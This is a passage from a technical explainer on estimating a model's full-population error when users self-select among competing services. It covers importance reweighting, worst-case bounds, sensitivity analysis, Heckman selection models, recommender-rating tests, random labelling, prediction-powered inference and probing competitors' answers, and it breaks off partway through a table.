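The researchers tested the estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to US intensive-care units. One hospital was the source, and three others were targets. One target had younger patients and more African American patients, another had more white patients, and the third had older patients and more of unknown or "other" ethnicity. The source hospital also served as a comparison with no population change. In a partly simulated version, the researchers kept the patients' 26 real features but simulated the outcomes and which patients had labels, so they knew the true risk. Older patients had riskier outcomes and were less likely to have a label. At every setting, about 30% of source patients had a label. The researchers trained the model on 1,095 source patients and evaluated it with 730 others. The target samples contained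 1,829, 2,120 and 1,049 patients.

Over 20 repetitions at each of eight strengths of selection, their estimator had the least bias at all three target hospitals. The method of Morrison and colleagues, which corrects only for the change in population, overestimated the risk more as selection grew stronger. That method would also have been unbiased with a correct loss regression, so its regression was presumably wrong. Correcting only for missing labels worked when the population stayed the same but not at the other hospitals. Using both weights without a regression also gave noticeably biased estimates.

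The advantage in total error, which combines bias and variance, was less clear. Correcting only for the population did about as well at one hospital, and correcting only for missing labels did about as well at another. At the third, the uncertainty was too large to tell which method did best.

In a second experiment, the outcomes were real laboratory results, such as signs of heart strain or low blood oxygen, and only patients whose doctors had ordered the test had labels. For heart strain at two hospitals and low oxygen at one, the new estimates were well above both the uncorrected loss and the loss corrected only for missing labels. The experiment shows that the choice of method affects the estimate, but it can't show which method is right because the outcomes of untested patients are unknown.

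Ulichney and Coston then violated each assumption in turn on fully simulated data:

| Violation | Effect on the new estimator |
|---|---|
| A hidden variable affects both the outcome and whether the label is on record | Bias grows with the hidden variable's influence |
| Labels given the features differ between source and target | Bias grows with the difference |
| No labels in one extreme region of the source | Still unbiased |
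| More of the target lies where source records are rare | Less bias and total error than every alternative |

The method therefore does not protect against selection on outcomes. The third result is less reassuring than it looks because the missing region was at the low end of the features, while the simulated targets were generally skewed towards the high end, so the gap probably affected few target people. If most of the target lay in a region without labels, the estimate would depend on extrapolation.

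### Predicting accuracy from the model's confidence

Classifiers usually output a probability for each possible label, and the highest one is a measure of confidence. If confidence always matched the probability of being correct, the average confidence over a population sample would equal the model's accuracy on that sample. This method would not need importance weights, which is useful for images and text, where they are hard to estimate.

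Neural networks are often overconfident, so researchers adjust their confidence scores before using them to predict error. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) choose a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled examples below it equals the model's error rate on those examples. They then use the share of new, unlabelled examples below the threshold as the predicted error. This was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods on various image and language tasks.

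In the running example, the threshold would leave 7.7% of users below it. If 4% of type A and 30% of type B are below the threshold, the predicted full-population error is 19.6%. If the model is equally confident about both types, 7.7% of each are below it, and the predicted error is no better an estimate than the observed error.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every kind of shift. Suppose half of a learner's users have the label yes. A feature is present for 90% of the users labeled yes and 20% of those labeled no, and the model predicts yes whenever the feature is present, so it is wrong for 15% of users. The feature is present for 55% of users but 34% of the population. Under covariate shift, the population error is 13.5%. If users instead chose the model according to their label alone, only 20% of the population would have the label yes and the error would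 be 18%. The user records and population features are identical in both cases, so no method that relies on them can estimate the error correctly in both.

A more recent method, MOVAL, adjusts confidence separately for each label (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*). They designed it for data in which some labels are rare, because a single adjustment for all labels can match overall accuracy while misjudging the rare ones. Across 6,572 test settings, it reduced the error of performance estimates by 43% in real-world classification and by more than half in outlining regions of images. They mainly studied changes in how images were taken, such as a change of scanner, which is a different problem from users leaving. The adjustment also relies on labelled data from the original setting, so it can fail if the same confidence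 corresponds to a different accuracy for the people who are absent.

Two other studies show how this happens. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images under disturbances such as cloud and blur. On clean images, discarding the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on the rest. The benefit disappeared as the disturbances became more severe, and for the most overconfident models accuracy got worse. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, explain that an image can be unusual in ways that hardly affect the confidence score. Adding a measure of how far an image is from known examples of its predicted label matched or improved error detection in 382 of 385 comparisons. This measure helps flag individual predictions, but it does not turn confidence into an estimate of full-population risk.

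### When the features themselves are wrong

Every method so far requires each feature to mean the same thing in both files. In the running example, suppose the population file wrongly records a quarter of type A people as type B. The population then appears to be 70% type B, and the weighted estimate is 22.2% instead of 19.6%.

Leest and colleagues studied faults of this kind in a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. They estimated its F1 score, a measure of classification performance from 0 to 1, after the population changed, after a failed join set half the users' activity to zero, or both. For comparison, they also assumed that performance hadn't changed at all:

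| What changed | Average error assuming no change | Average error with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Reweighting was very accurate when the population changed, but less accurate than not reweighting when the join failed. Because of the failed join, many people who were still active and unlikely to leave had a recorded activity of zero. Reweighting to match the faulty data gave too much weight to users who really had stopped listening, who were much more likely to leave.

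Their solution is to apply the same fault to the labelled data, run the model on the damaged records, and estimate the weights only from features or records that the fault didn't touch. They capped the weights at 5. With simulated faults that made features go missing, the average errors in estimated accuracy were:

| Data | No change assumed | Reweighting | Fault reproduced, then reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
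| Twelve public datasets | 3.4 points | 2.6 points | 1.7 points |
| Music subscriptions | 13.5 points | 4.9 points | 3.0 points |
| Loan defaults | 6.7 points | 1.8 points | 1.5 points |

The combined method was usually the best, but for loan defaults it estimated the F1 score slightly less accurately than assuming no change did. The main experiments assumed that engineers had identified every fault, and errors grew when some went unnoticed. In a twelve-week demonstration, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The cause of that fall is unknown.

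### Checks before trusting the figure

The evaluation records must be separate from the training records, and the features need the same definitions, units and treatment of missing values in both files. The weights should use features that affect both choice and loss, and Morrison and colleagues allow these to include features that the prediction model ignores. A feature that affects only choice, as phone brand sometimes does, makes the weights more uneven without removing any bias.

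Before normalising, the weights should average about 1 across users. If part of the population has no counterpart among users, the correct weights average only the share of the population that does. In the running example, that average would be 0.4 if no type B person chose the model. A classifier can hide this problem by smoothing over the missing region, so it also helps to count the users in each important group. After weighting, the users' features should match the population's, including combinations of features and the model's predictions.

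The effective sample size and the share of total weight held by the few most heavily weighted users show whether the estimate depends on a handful of records. The learner should also try several caps on the weights. If the estimate keeps rising with the cap, as it did from 8.4% to 19.6% in the 1% example, the capped estimate is unreliable. To calculate the margin of error, the learner should resample both files and re-estimate the weights each time, so that the interval includes the uncertainty in the weights.

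Comparing the weighting, outcome regression and doubly robust estimates can reveal a badly fitted model or weak overlap. A more demanding test is to treat one region or age group of the learner's own users as the target, hide their labels, and check whether the method recovers their actual loss. If it doesn't, that is a good reason to distrust the full-population estimate.

All these checks can pass even when selection is not on features. For learner 1 in the two-group market, every weight is 1, so the effective sample size is the full number of users and all three estimates of its risk are zero, although its true risk is 90.

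## Estimating the risk when users choose by how well the model serves them

Reweighting fails for learner 1 because its users choose by loss, and the loss depends on the label. The model predicts the same label for two people with identical features, but their true labels can differ, so the prediction may be right for one and wrong for the other. If people choose the service that works best for them, the person whose label is predicted correctly is more likely to become a user. Among users with the same features, the people the model serves well are then over-represented, so the covariate shift assumption fails.

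In the two-group market, the covariate shift assumption fails for both labels. It requires P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1 | x) to equal 1 for each label. The chance of choosing learner 1 is 0.1 at every x, but everyone with the label 9x chooses it and nobody with the label −x does, so the ratio is 10 for the first label and 0 for the second.

Learner 1's records would be the same if the absent people had a slope of 5 instead of −1, but its risk would be 14.4 instead of 90. Estimating the risk therefore requires either an assumption about the absent people or information from outside the learner's own records. The first methods below make the weakest assumptions.

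### Worst-case bounds

The least a learner can assume is that the loss has a minimum and a maximum. The econometrician Charles Manski is known for bounds of this kind, which fill in the missing data first in the best possible way and then in the worst. For an error rate they are

wL ≤ R ≤ wL + (1 − w).

In the running example, the model makes 324 errors on its users, and 5,800 people are absent. The full-population error would be 3.2% if the model were right for everyone absent and 61.2% if it were wrong for all of them. This range is 58 percentage points wide because 58% of the population is absent, so only observing a larger share of the population can narrow it.

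These bounds hold however people choose, but they require a limit on the loss. Squared error has no upper limit unless the labels are bounded. In the market that Narang and colleagues construct, x is spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, so no label exceeds 15.6 in absolute value. If that limit were available to learner 1, the bounds would show only that its risk lies between 0 and about 510.

The bound on the difference between two models' errors can be much tighter. If both models predict the same label for an absent person, they have the same loss on that person, whatever the true label is. Suppose a learner has features for the absent people and finds that a new model disagrees with the old one on 5% of those people. In the running example, absent people could change the difference between the two models' full-population errors by at most 0.58 × 5 = 2.9 percentage points in either direction.

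A learner may also assume that the model serves absent people of each type no better than it serves users of that type. This raises the lower bound from 3.2% to 19.6% and leaves the upper bound at 61.2%. The assumption is plausible when people choose by loss, but it can fail when habit influences their choices. In the swapped equilibrium of the two-group market, learner 2 had a higher loss on its users than on absent people.

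### Sensitivity analysis

The worst case is usually too pessimistic to guide a decision. A sensitivity analysis instead assumes a limit on how much the absent people differ from the observed users and shows how the estimate changes as that limit is relaxed.

Let δ be the largest allowed ratio between the error rate on absent people and the error rate on users of the same type. If the two rates were equal, the model would make 1,636 errors on absent people, so the highest possible full-population error is

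(324 + 1,636 × δ) / 10,000

as long as neither type's error rate goes above 100%. With δ = 1 this is 19.6%, the reweighted estimate. With δ = 2 it is 36.0%. The learner can also turn the calculation round. If it will enter a new market only when the error is below 25%, the decision is safe unless absent people have more than 1.33 times the error rate of similar users.

The more relevant features the learner records, the smaller δ needs to be. Without a record of type, the learner would compare all absent people with all users, and it would need δ = 3.7 just to reach the true error of 19.6%. The data can't determine δ, but the learner can choose a value by hiding a feature it does record and calculating the δ that would have covered its effect. Assuming the unrecorded influences matter less than type does, 3.7 is a cautious limit. Comparing first-time and established users gives another rough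 benchmark.

Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, place the limit on choice instead of on error rates. Their model, conditional Γ-biased sampling, requires

1/Γ ≤ P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1 | x) ≤ Γ

for every x and y. Features can affect choice as strongly as they like, and Γ limits only the effect that the label still has once the features are known. Γ = 1 means selection on features. An equivalent statement is that each label, given the features, is between 1/Γ and Γ times as common in the population as among users.

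To find the highest risk this allows, the learner sorts users with the same features by their loss. It gives a weight of Γ to the highest losses and 1/Γ to the rest. These weights must average 1, so the high-loss group has to be a fraction 1/(Γ + 1) of the users. The learner then multiplies by the ordinary feature weights and averages:

highest R = E[ r(x) × v × ℓ | S = 1 ]

where v is Γ or 1/Γ. With Γ = 2, the worst third of losses count double and the others count half. Among type B users, the 30% of predictions that are wrong all fall in the worst third, so type B's error could be as high as 60%. Type A's could be 8%, which gives 39.2% overall.

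| Value of δ or Γ | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest error with limit δ | 19.6% | 27.8% | 36.0% | 52.3% |
| Highest error with limit Γ | 19.6% | 29.4% | 39.2% | 50.8% |

The two rows differ because δ applies only to absent people, while Γ applies to everyone with the same features, including users. Setting δ = 2 has the same effect as Γ = 1.9 for type B, of whom 90% are absent, and as Γ = 1.1 for type A, of whom 10% are absent. When δ and Γ are both 3, the Γ limit gives the lower figure because it also restricts how over-represented the well-served people can be.

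*Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (Shuqiang Zhang, Yuchao Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that limits the odds of being in the data. In the running example, a limit of 2 gives 36.0%, the same as δ = 2, because the odds determine how many absent people each user represents.

Sahoo and colleagues mainly use their model to train predictors that hold up in the worst case, but their tests also help show whether selection beyond the recorded features matters. In one test, they resampled the records of 19,571 intensive-care patients so that the chance of inclusion depended on the label, length of stay. Predictors trained with a larger Γ did worse on the resampled data and better on the original data.

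Their second test used real surveys. They trained on 1.1 million responses to an online US survey with a response rate of 2% to 10%, and predicted anxiety and depression scores in a telephone survey with a response rate of 44%. Raising Γ up to a point improved predictions for the telephone survey, even when they also adjusted for differences in the features. This suggests that the 44 features did not account for all the selection. But the telephone survey asked a different mental-health question, and they converted the answers to the online survey's scale, so part of the difference between the surveys may come from measurement.

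Both limits fail in the two-group market. Learner 1 has zero loss on all of its users, so multiplying that loss by any δ or Γ still gives zero. No finite Γ is correct, because people from group 2 never choose learner 1. These methods need some badly served people in the data.

### Selection models and instruments

A selection model estimates the link between choice and loss instead of assuming a limit on it. In return, it requires stronger assumptions about the form of that link. The economist James Heckman published the best-known version in 1979. It has one equation for choice and one for the outcome, which here is the loss:

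S = 1 if a(x, v) + u > 0

ℓ = h(x) + e

The function a describes how strongly a person's circumstances favour the model, and h(x) is the average loss for people with features x. The variable v affects choice but not loss. The terms u and e cover everything the learner doesn't record. If u and e are negatively correlated, people who are unusually keen on the model tend to have unusually low losses.

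Suppose u and e are jointly normal and u has variance one. Then

E[ℓ | x, v, S = 1] = h(x) + c × λ

where c is the covariance of u and e. The term λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, is the standard normal density at a divided by the cumulative probability at a. It is large when few people choose the model and falls to zero when everyone does. Heckman's method first estimates the choice equation, which gives a λ for each user. It then regresses the loss on the features and λ. Averaging the estimated h(x) over the population gives the full-population risk.

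As an example, suppose a phone maker installs a service by default on a randomly selected half of its phones. Among people with the same features, 60% use the service if it came installed and 20% if it did not:

| | Installed by default | Not installed |
|---|---|---|
| Share who use the service | 60% | 20% |
| λ | 0.644 | 1.400 |
| Observed loss | 8.71 | 7.20 |

The observed loss falls by 1.51 as λ rises by 0.756, so c is −2. Extrapolating to λ = 0, where everybody would use the service, gives a full-population risk of 8.71 + 2 × 0.644 = 10.0. Both observed losses are too low, but the less selective group's loss is closer to this risk.

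Economists call a variable like the default installation an instrument. It has to change who chooses the service without changing the loss anyone would have, and it has to be unrelated to the unrecorded influences on choice and loss. An outage at a rival or a change in price might also qualify, but an outage may bring in people with urgent and unusually difficult requests, and a price change may coincide with a new version of the model. The default installation can fail too if people who use a service only because it came with the phone give it less information about themselves, which would make its predictions worse.

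Without an instrument, the estimate depends on the assumed shapes of the distributions and of the functions a and h. Zhang and colleagues fit a model of this kind to recommender ratings, using the same features in both equations. They estimate the correlation between the two unrecorded terms by maximum likelihood and argue that this avoids the expense of collecting randomised data.

However, when the outcome is a yes or no and the functions can take any form, every correlation fits the records equally well. For type B in the running example, the records show that 10% choose the model and that it errs on 30% of those. A correlation of zero fits both figures and implies a 30% error rate for all of type B. A correlation of about −0.26 also fits both and implies 48%, which is type B's overall rate in the 50% population from the earlier comparison. A method that picks one correlation must therefore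 rely on restrictions on how the features enter the equations. Zhang and colleagues report that their method works well on three real data sets. Good predictions support those restrictions but don't establish that the estimated correlation is right.

An instrument reduces this problem, but the extrapolation still depends on the assumed form, especially when few people choose the service. Suppose the default installation raised use only from 5% to 10%, with c = −2 and a true risk of 10 as before. The observed losses would be 5.87 and 6.49, and the normal model would recover 10.0. If average loss instead rose linearly with people's reluctance to use the service, the same losses would give an estimate of 17.6. With use rising from 20% to 60%, the linear estimate would be 10.2, close to the normal model's, because the extrapolation would cover less of the population.

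Narang and colleagues point out that research on sample selection usually takes the selection rule as given, whereas in these markets it depends on the competitors' models. A learner would therefore have to re-estimate the choice equation whenever a rival retrained. The loss is also rarely normally distributed, since classification errors are zero or one and squared errors are never negative, so it can make more sense to model the label first and calculate the loss from it.

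### When people always take the best outcome

Heckman's choice equation allows almost any reason for choosing. In a narrower model, people choose whichever option gives them the best outcome. The economist Andrew Roy gave the example in 1951 of villagers who either hunt or fish, depending on which would earn them more. Nobody sees what the hunters would have earned by fishing, so a regression on the fishers' incomes gives a biased estimate of what makes a good fisher.

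*What Makes A Good Fisherman?* (Cherapanamjeri, Ilyas and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for k options. Each option's outcome is a linear function of a person's features plus normal noise, and the analyst sees only the largest outcome. If the outcome is minus the loss, the option with the largest outcome is the one with the lowest loss.

The bias can be substantial even when no service is better than another. If two services have independent, normally distributed scores with the same mean, users' scores at the service they choose average 0.56 standard deviations above that service's population mean. With four services, the difference is 1.03 standard deviations.

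In the easier version of the problem, the analyst knows which option each person chose. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give an algorithm that searches for the coefficients that make the recorded choices and outcomes most likely. This requires averaging over outcomes nobody saw, so the algorithm repeatedly simulates them from its current estimates and adjusts the estimates. They prove that the squared error in the coefficients shrinks in proportion to log(n)/n for n records, and that the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of features and options.

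The guarantee requires that the noise be independent across options and have a known variance, that the analyst know the choice rule, and that each option have a reasonable chance of being chosen at every recorded set of features. The proof also covers choice rules other than "take the largest".

In the harder version, the analyst sees the largest outcome but not which option produced it. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that the coefficients can still be recovered in principle if the features are normally distributed. Their practical algorithm also needs the options' coefficients to be clearly distinct. With more than two options, its accuracy is limited and its running time is exponential in a polynomial of k, the number of options.

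*Can SGD Select Good Fishermen?* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Zhou, 2025) reports that Gaitonde and Mossel later achieved any desired accuracy, and it gives a faster algorithm. The new algorithm's running time still grows steeply with the number of options, but greater accuracy no longer multiplies that growth. The paper also cites a proof that no method can identify the coefficients in general if the options are too similar.

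Even the easier version requires more data than a competing learner normally has, because it uses outcomes from the users of every service. A regulator or a survey firm might be able to collect those outcomes. The assumption of independent noise is also doubtful for prediction services, since an unusual request is often difficult for all of them. If the two services' scores had a correlation of 0.5, users' advantage would be 0.40 standard deviations instead of 0.56, and a correction based on independence would overcorrect. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues leave more complicated correlations open.

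### How random choices help

Some people choose a service without comparing losses, and their data can show how well the model does on people it serves badly. Under Su and Dean's random-choice rule, each person chooses at random with probability ζ. With four services and ζ = 0.2, a learner sees a person with probability 0.85 if its own model is best for them, and with probability 0.05 if another service is best.

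Suppose the learner's model is best for 3,000 out of 10,000 people. It errs on 4% of them and on 40% of the others:

| | Learner is best | Another service is best |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Chance of choosing the learner | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Users | 2,550 | 350 |
| Errors on users | 102 | 140 |
| Errors divided by the chance | 120 | 2,800 |

The observed error rate is 242 out of 2,900, or 8.3%. Dividing each user's loss by that user's chance of appearing gives 2,920 errors per 10,000 people, or 29.2%, which is the true rate. The unequal weights reduce the effective sample size from 2,900 to about 700.

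This calculation works only if the learner knows which column each user belongs in. If it mistook half of the 350 for users it serves best, the normalised estimate would drop to 23.9%. Features alone may not help, and in the two-group market they contain no information about which service suits a user. But the learner has the labels of its own users, and if it could also see what its rivals would have predicted for them, it could work out which service had the lowest loss for each one.

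In the two-group market, that would be enough to recover the true risk. Suppose 20% of people choose at random between the two services, while the slopes stay at 9 and −1. Half of learner 1's users then come from each group, and its observed loss is 50. Feature weights are still all 1, so they leave the estimate at 50. Weights based on each group's actual chance of choosing learner 1, 0.9 for group 1 and 0.1 for group 2, raise it to 90.

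The learner must also know ζ. As a partial check, the reciprocals of the chances should add up to the population size, as they do here (2,550/0.85 + 350/0.05 = 10,000). A wrong ζ usually breaks this equality, but a mistake about which users belong in which column can break it too.

Pooling data can help when no single service has data on everyone. *Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (2019) combines several samples, each with its own selection rule, which may depend on the label. The samples must cover the whole population together, but each one can have gaps. The two specialists' records meet this condition when combined, although neither learner's records meet it alone.

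### Tests on recommender ratings

Recommender systems offer a rare chance to check such estimates against the truth. People mostly rate films and songs they expected to like, so the ratings a service collects are too favourable. But researchers can also ask people to rate items drawn at random. For these systems, the unit of analysis is a user–item pair, and the missing data are the ratings users never gave.

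Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, first ran a simulation in which they knew every rating. They filled in a table of film ratings from MovieLens, then revealed about 5% of it. Ratings of four or five stars had the highest chance of being revealed, and the chance fell by a factor of four for each star below four. One-star ratings made up roughly half of the full table but only about 6% of the revealed ratings.

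The experiment compared two estimates of mean absolute error for five artificial predictors. The unweighted estimate averaged the errors over the revealed ratings, and the weighted estimate divided each error by the probability that its rating would be revealed.

| Artificial predictor | True error | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives five stars to some one-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
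| Gives five stars to some four-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |
| One star too low, with one star becoming five | 2.579 | 1.168 | 2.581 |
| Random errors, larger for low ratings | 1.306 | 0.912 | 1.304 |
| Three stars for low ratings, four for high ones | 1.320 | 0.387 | 1.314 |

The first predictor is about four times as bad as the second, but the unweighted estimate makes the first look far better because one-star films rarely appear in the data. The weighted estimates are almost exact. Weighting corrects for this selection on outcomes because Schnabel and colleagues knew how the chance of appearing depended on the label.

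A real service has to estimate that chance. If it depends only on the number of stars, Bayes' rule gives

P(observed | r stars) = P(r stars | observed) × P(observed) / P(r stars).

The service can count the first two quantities on the right in its own records. The last is the share of all possible ratings, including those nobody gave, that would have r stars. Schnabel and colleagues estimated it from a small random sample. In their simulations, the weighted estimates were never worse than the unweighted ones, even when that sample was small and the chances were poorly estimated.

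They then trained models on two real data sets and tested them on randomly chosen items. Yahoo! R3 has over 300,000 ratings of songs that 15,400 users selected themselves, and 5,400 of those users also rated ten random songs each. For Coat, 290 paid online workers each rated 24 coats they had picked in a simulated shop and 16 random ones.

| | Yahoo! R3 | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the weights | Star ratings, using 5% of the random ratings | Features of users and coats |
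| Squared error without weights | 1.891 | 1.202 |
| Squared error with weights | 0.989 | 1.093 |

Weighting cut the squared error by 48% on Yahoo! R3 and by 9% on Coat. Only on Yahoo! R3 could the weights depend on the rating itself, and estimating them required about 2,700 ratings of randomly chosen songs. The data sets also differ in size and in how people chose items, so the weights may not explain all of the difference. The Yahoo! weights assume that all users are equally likely to rate any song they would give five stars.

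Researchers still use these data sets, along with newer ones from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) adds KuaiRec, whose test set is a dense table of 1,411 users and 3,327 videos. *ConAlign* (2026) adds KuaiRand, which comes from the platform's recommendation logs.

Scores from different papers are often hard to compare. On Coat and Yahoo! R3, *ConAlign* counts ratings above three stars as positive, while *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* also counts three-star ratings. *ConAlign* also trains on half of the random ratings, so its results apply to a service that already has such ratings. Both datasets randomly sample items, not people. Tests on them can therefore show how well a method estimates the ratings that existing users didn't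 give, but the data include no one who stayed away from the service.

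## Getting labels for users who stay away

A learner can avoid most of the assumptions in the last two sections by collecting labels from people who don't use its model. The most direct way is to draw people at random from the whole population, get their true labels and run the model on their features. The learner decides who is in this sample, so the average loss on it is an unbiased estimate of full-population risk however people choose between services.

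### How many labels a random sample needs

When the loss is 0 or 1, the 95% margin of error for n random labels is 1.96 × √(R(1 − R)/n). In the running example R is 19.6%, so a margin of 5 percentage points requires

n = 1.96² × 0.196 × 0.804 / 0.05² ≈ 242.

A learner doesn't know R in advance. It can plan for 50%, the error rate at which the margin is widest, and collect 384 labels. The formula also relies on a normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the approximation and holds for any loss between 0 and 1:

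P(|average loss − R| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

Setting t to 0.05 and the right side to 5% gives n = 738, about three times as many labels.

These numbers barely depend on the size of the population, and they are small compared with the learner's 4,200 user records. Those records were the same in the 30% population and the 50% population, but a random sample of 242 people would distinguish the two about 97% of the time.

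The learner needs fewer labels if it can identify its users. It already has a good estimate of their loss, so it needs new labels only for absent people, who make up 58% of the population. About 105 labels give a margin of 8.6 points on the absent people's error rate, which contributes 5 points to the margin on R. A learner that records type but can't identify absent people can oversample type B people, because their losses vary more, and then reweight. With 78% of the sample from type B, it needs about 192 labels.

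The same sample can also test later models, as long as the learner never uses it to train or tune them. Testing more models raises the chance that at least one estimate is far off. For 20 models fixed in advance, 1,337 labels are enough, by Hoeffding's inequality, to keep all the estimates within 5 points of the truth with 95% probability.

Labels from randomly drawn people also expose the failure in the two-group market, which no analysis of learner 1's own records could reveal. There is a 99% chance that two people drawn at random include at least one member of group 2, and learner 1's loss on a group 2 member with x = 1 is 100.

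### Refusal, payment and follow-up

The learner can choose at random whom to invite, but the people it invites can refuse. Suppose 60% of those the model would get right agree to take part, compared with 40% of those it would get wrong, perhaps because similar products have served them badly. The response rate would then be 56%, and the error rate among those who respond would be 14.0%, compared with a true rate of 19.6%. With 242 responses, a typical 95% interval would run from 9.6% to 18.4% and exclude the true rate.

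This is selection on outcomes again, and better statistics can't remove it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) compared several estimators on house-price data. All of them, including the plain average of the labelled cases, were biased when the chance of having a label depended on the label itself.

The worst-case bounds from the previous section show how far refusals could throw off the error estimate. If 10% of the people invited refuse and the error rate among the rest is 19.6%, the error rate for everyone invited is between 17.6% and 27.6%. If 44% refuse, the range is 44 percentage points wide.

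Payment can bring in people who have no interest in the product. A flat fee for everyone invited is safer than one that depends on their answers, because paying for particular answers could influence the labels. The fee should be for supplying the label, such as a transcript of what the person said, and shouldn't require anyone to adopt the service.

Follow-up is a cheaper way to deal with the refusals that remain. Suppose the learner invites 500 people and 220 refuse. It then picks 55 of those 220 at random and puts much more effort into reaching them, with a larger payment or a personal visit. If all 55 take part, their error rate should be about 26.8%, and the combined estimate is

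0.56 × 14.0 + 0.44 × 26.8 = 19.6%.

The margin of error is about 5.7 points, because each of the 55 represents four people. If some of the 55 also refuse, part of the bias remains.

A volunteer panel is not a substitute for random invitations, even if it pays well. Random invitations can also give inaccurate results, as they did in the Axios–Ipsos vaccination survey.

### Correcting cheap labels with a few true ones

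Predicted labels are often easier to get than true labels. A language model, for instance, can predict labels for thousands of requests, and the learner can score its own model against those predictions. If the predictions are biased, the resulting estimate is precise but wrong.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small number of true labels to measure this bias and remove it. Let g be a person's predicted loss, calculated from the guess, and ℓ the true loss. With N people who have only predictions and n people who also have true labels, the estimate is

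R̂ = average of g over the N people + average of (ℓ − g) over the n people.

Suppose a judge, the system that supplies the guesses, flags 80% of the model's errors in the running example and wrongly flags 2% of its correct predictions. It then flags 17.3% of the population. In a random sample with true labels, the true error rate exceeds the flagged rate by 2.3 points on average, and adding this difference brings the estimate to 19.6%.

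The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (ℓ − g)/n + variance of g/N).

A good judge usually predicts the loss correctly, so ℓ − g varies less than ℓ. With N = 10,000, this judge reduces the number of true labels needed for a 5-point margin from 242 to 86.

A poor judge can make the estimate noisier. The usual remedy is to multiply g by a number c between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed c, even if the predictions are biased. Song and colleagues describe a version called PPI++, which chooses c to minimise the variance and in large samples is never worse than using the true labels alone.

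| Judge | True labels for a 5-point margin, c = 1 | With the best c |
|---|---|---|
| None | 242 | 242 |
| Flags 80% of errors and 2% of correct predictions | 86 | 81 |
| Flags 50% of errors and 30% of correct predictions | 507 | 235 |

In small samples, having to estimate c reduces precision somewhat. Song and colleagues cite a result for normally distributed data that PPI++ improves on using true labels alone only if the correlation between prediction and truth exceeds 1/√(n − 2). The poor judge's correlation is 0.17. Classification errors aren't normally distributed, but as a rough guide, this judge would help with 242 labels, where the threshold is 0.06, but not with 30, where it is 0.19.

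The formula is the doubly robust estimate with every importance weight set to 1, which is correct here because the learner drew the labelled people at random. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, usually with simpler predictions, under the name "difference estimator".

Song and colleagues list three conditions for the original method:

- The people with true labels and the people without them come from the same population.
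- The judge learned from separate data. If it trained on the same labels that correct it, its errors look too small and the intervals are too narrow.
- Everyone has the features that the judge needs.

The first condition means the correction can't be measured on the learner's own users. In the running example, those users have fewer errors for the judge to miss, so measuring on them gives a correction of −0.3 points instead of +2.3. The resulting estimate is 17.0%, which is closer to the true error than the observed 7.7% but still 2.6 points too low.

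Another service's model can also supply the labels. In the two-group market, learner 1 could measure its risk against learner 2's labels. Its apparent risk would be 100, because learner 2 gives everyone the label −x, which is wrong for group 1. A random sample of true labels would supply the correction of −10. This method would need only about a fifth as many true labels as an estimate made without learner 2.

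### Training on other services' answers

Narang and colleagues propose training on such answers, a method they call probing. It is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another model's outputs. The learner needs features from the whole population but true labels only from its own users.

Their algorithm has a preparation phase:

1. The learner draws n sets of features at random from the population.
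2. For each set, it asks one or more other services for a prediction and stores the median of their answers as if it were the label. Such a stand-in is a pseudo-label.

Each round of training then has two steps:

1. One user arrives and picks a service, which updates its model on that user's true label, as in ordinary streaming training.
2. Every probing learner also picks one of its stored examples at random and makes the update θ ← θ − ηp(∇ℓ(x̃, ỹ; θ) + λθ).

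Here x̃ and ỹ are the stored features and pseudo-label, and p is the weight on probing. The regularisation term λθ pulls the parameters towards zero. A learner makes the probing update in every round but trains on a true label only when a user picks that learner, so a given p has more influence on a learner with few users. For a learner with a tenth of the users, p = 0.1 gives pseudo-labels and true labels equal weight.

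The learners' models still converge when learners use probing. The stored answers never change, so the loss on them depends only on the learner's own parameters. Theorem 3 of Narang and colleagues adds p times this loss and its regularisation term to f, the average loss that users experience. Together, the learners reduce the resulting function, and their models converge to its stationary points. This holds even if the pseudo-labels are bad, so convergence doesn't show that probing has helped.

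Developers of language models already collect answers in this way. A Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model. Like the algorithm's stored examples, these answers came from a fixed source and the student could reuse them.

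### Whom to ask

The value of probing depends on how close the pseudo-labels are to the truth. Let B be an upper limit on the average squared difference between the pseudo-label and the true label over the population, and let ε be the lowest full-population risk that any single model of the learner's type can achieve. Narang and colleagues derive B in four scenarios:

| Scenario | What the learner must know | What must be true of the services at the start | Whom it asks | B |
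|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority good | Nothing | More than half have parameters within a distance r of the best model's | All services | 2b²r² + 2ε |
| Market leader | Which service leads | The leader's full-population risk is at most ξ | The leader | ξ |
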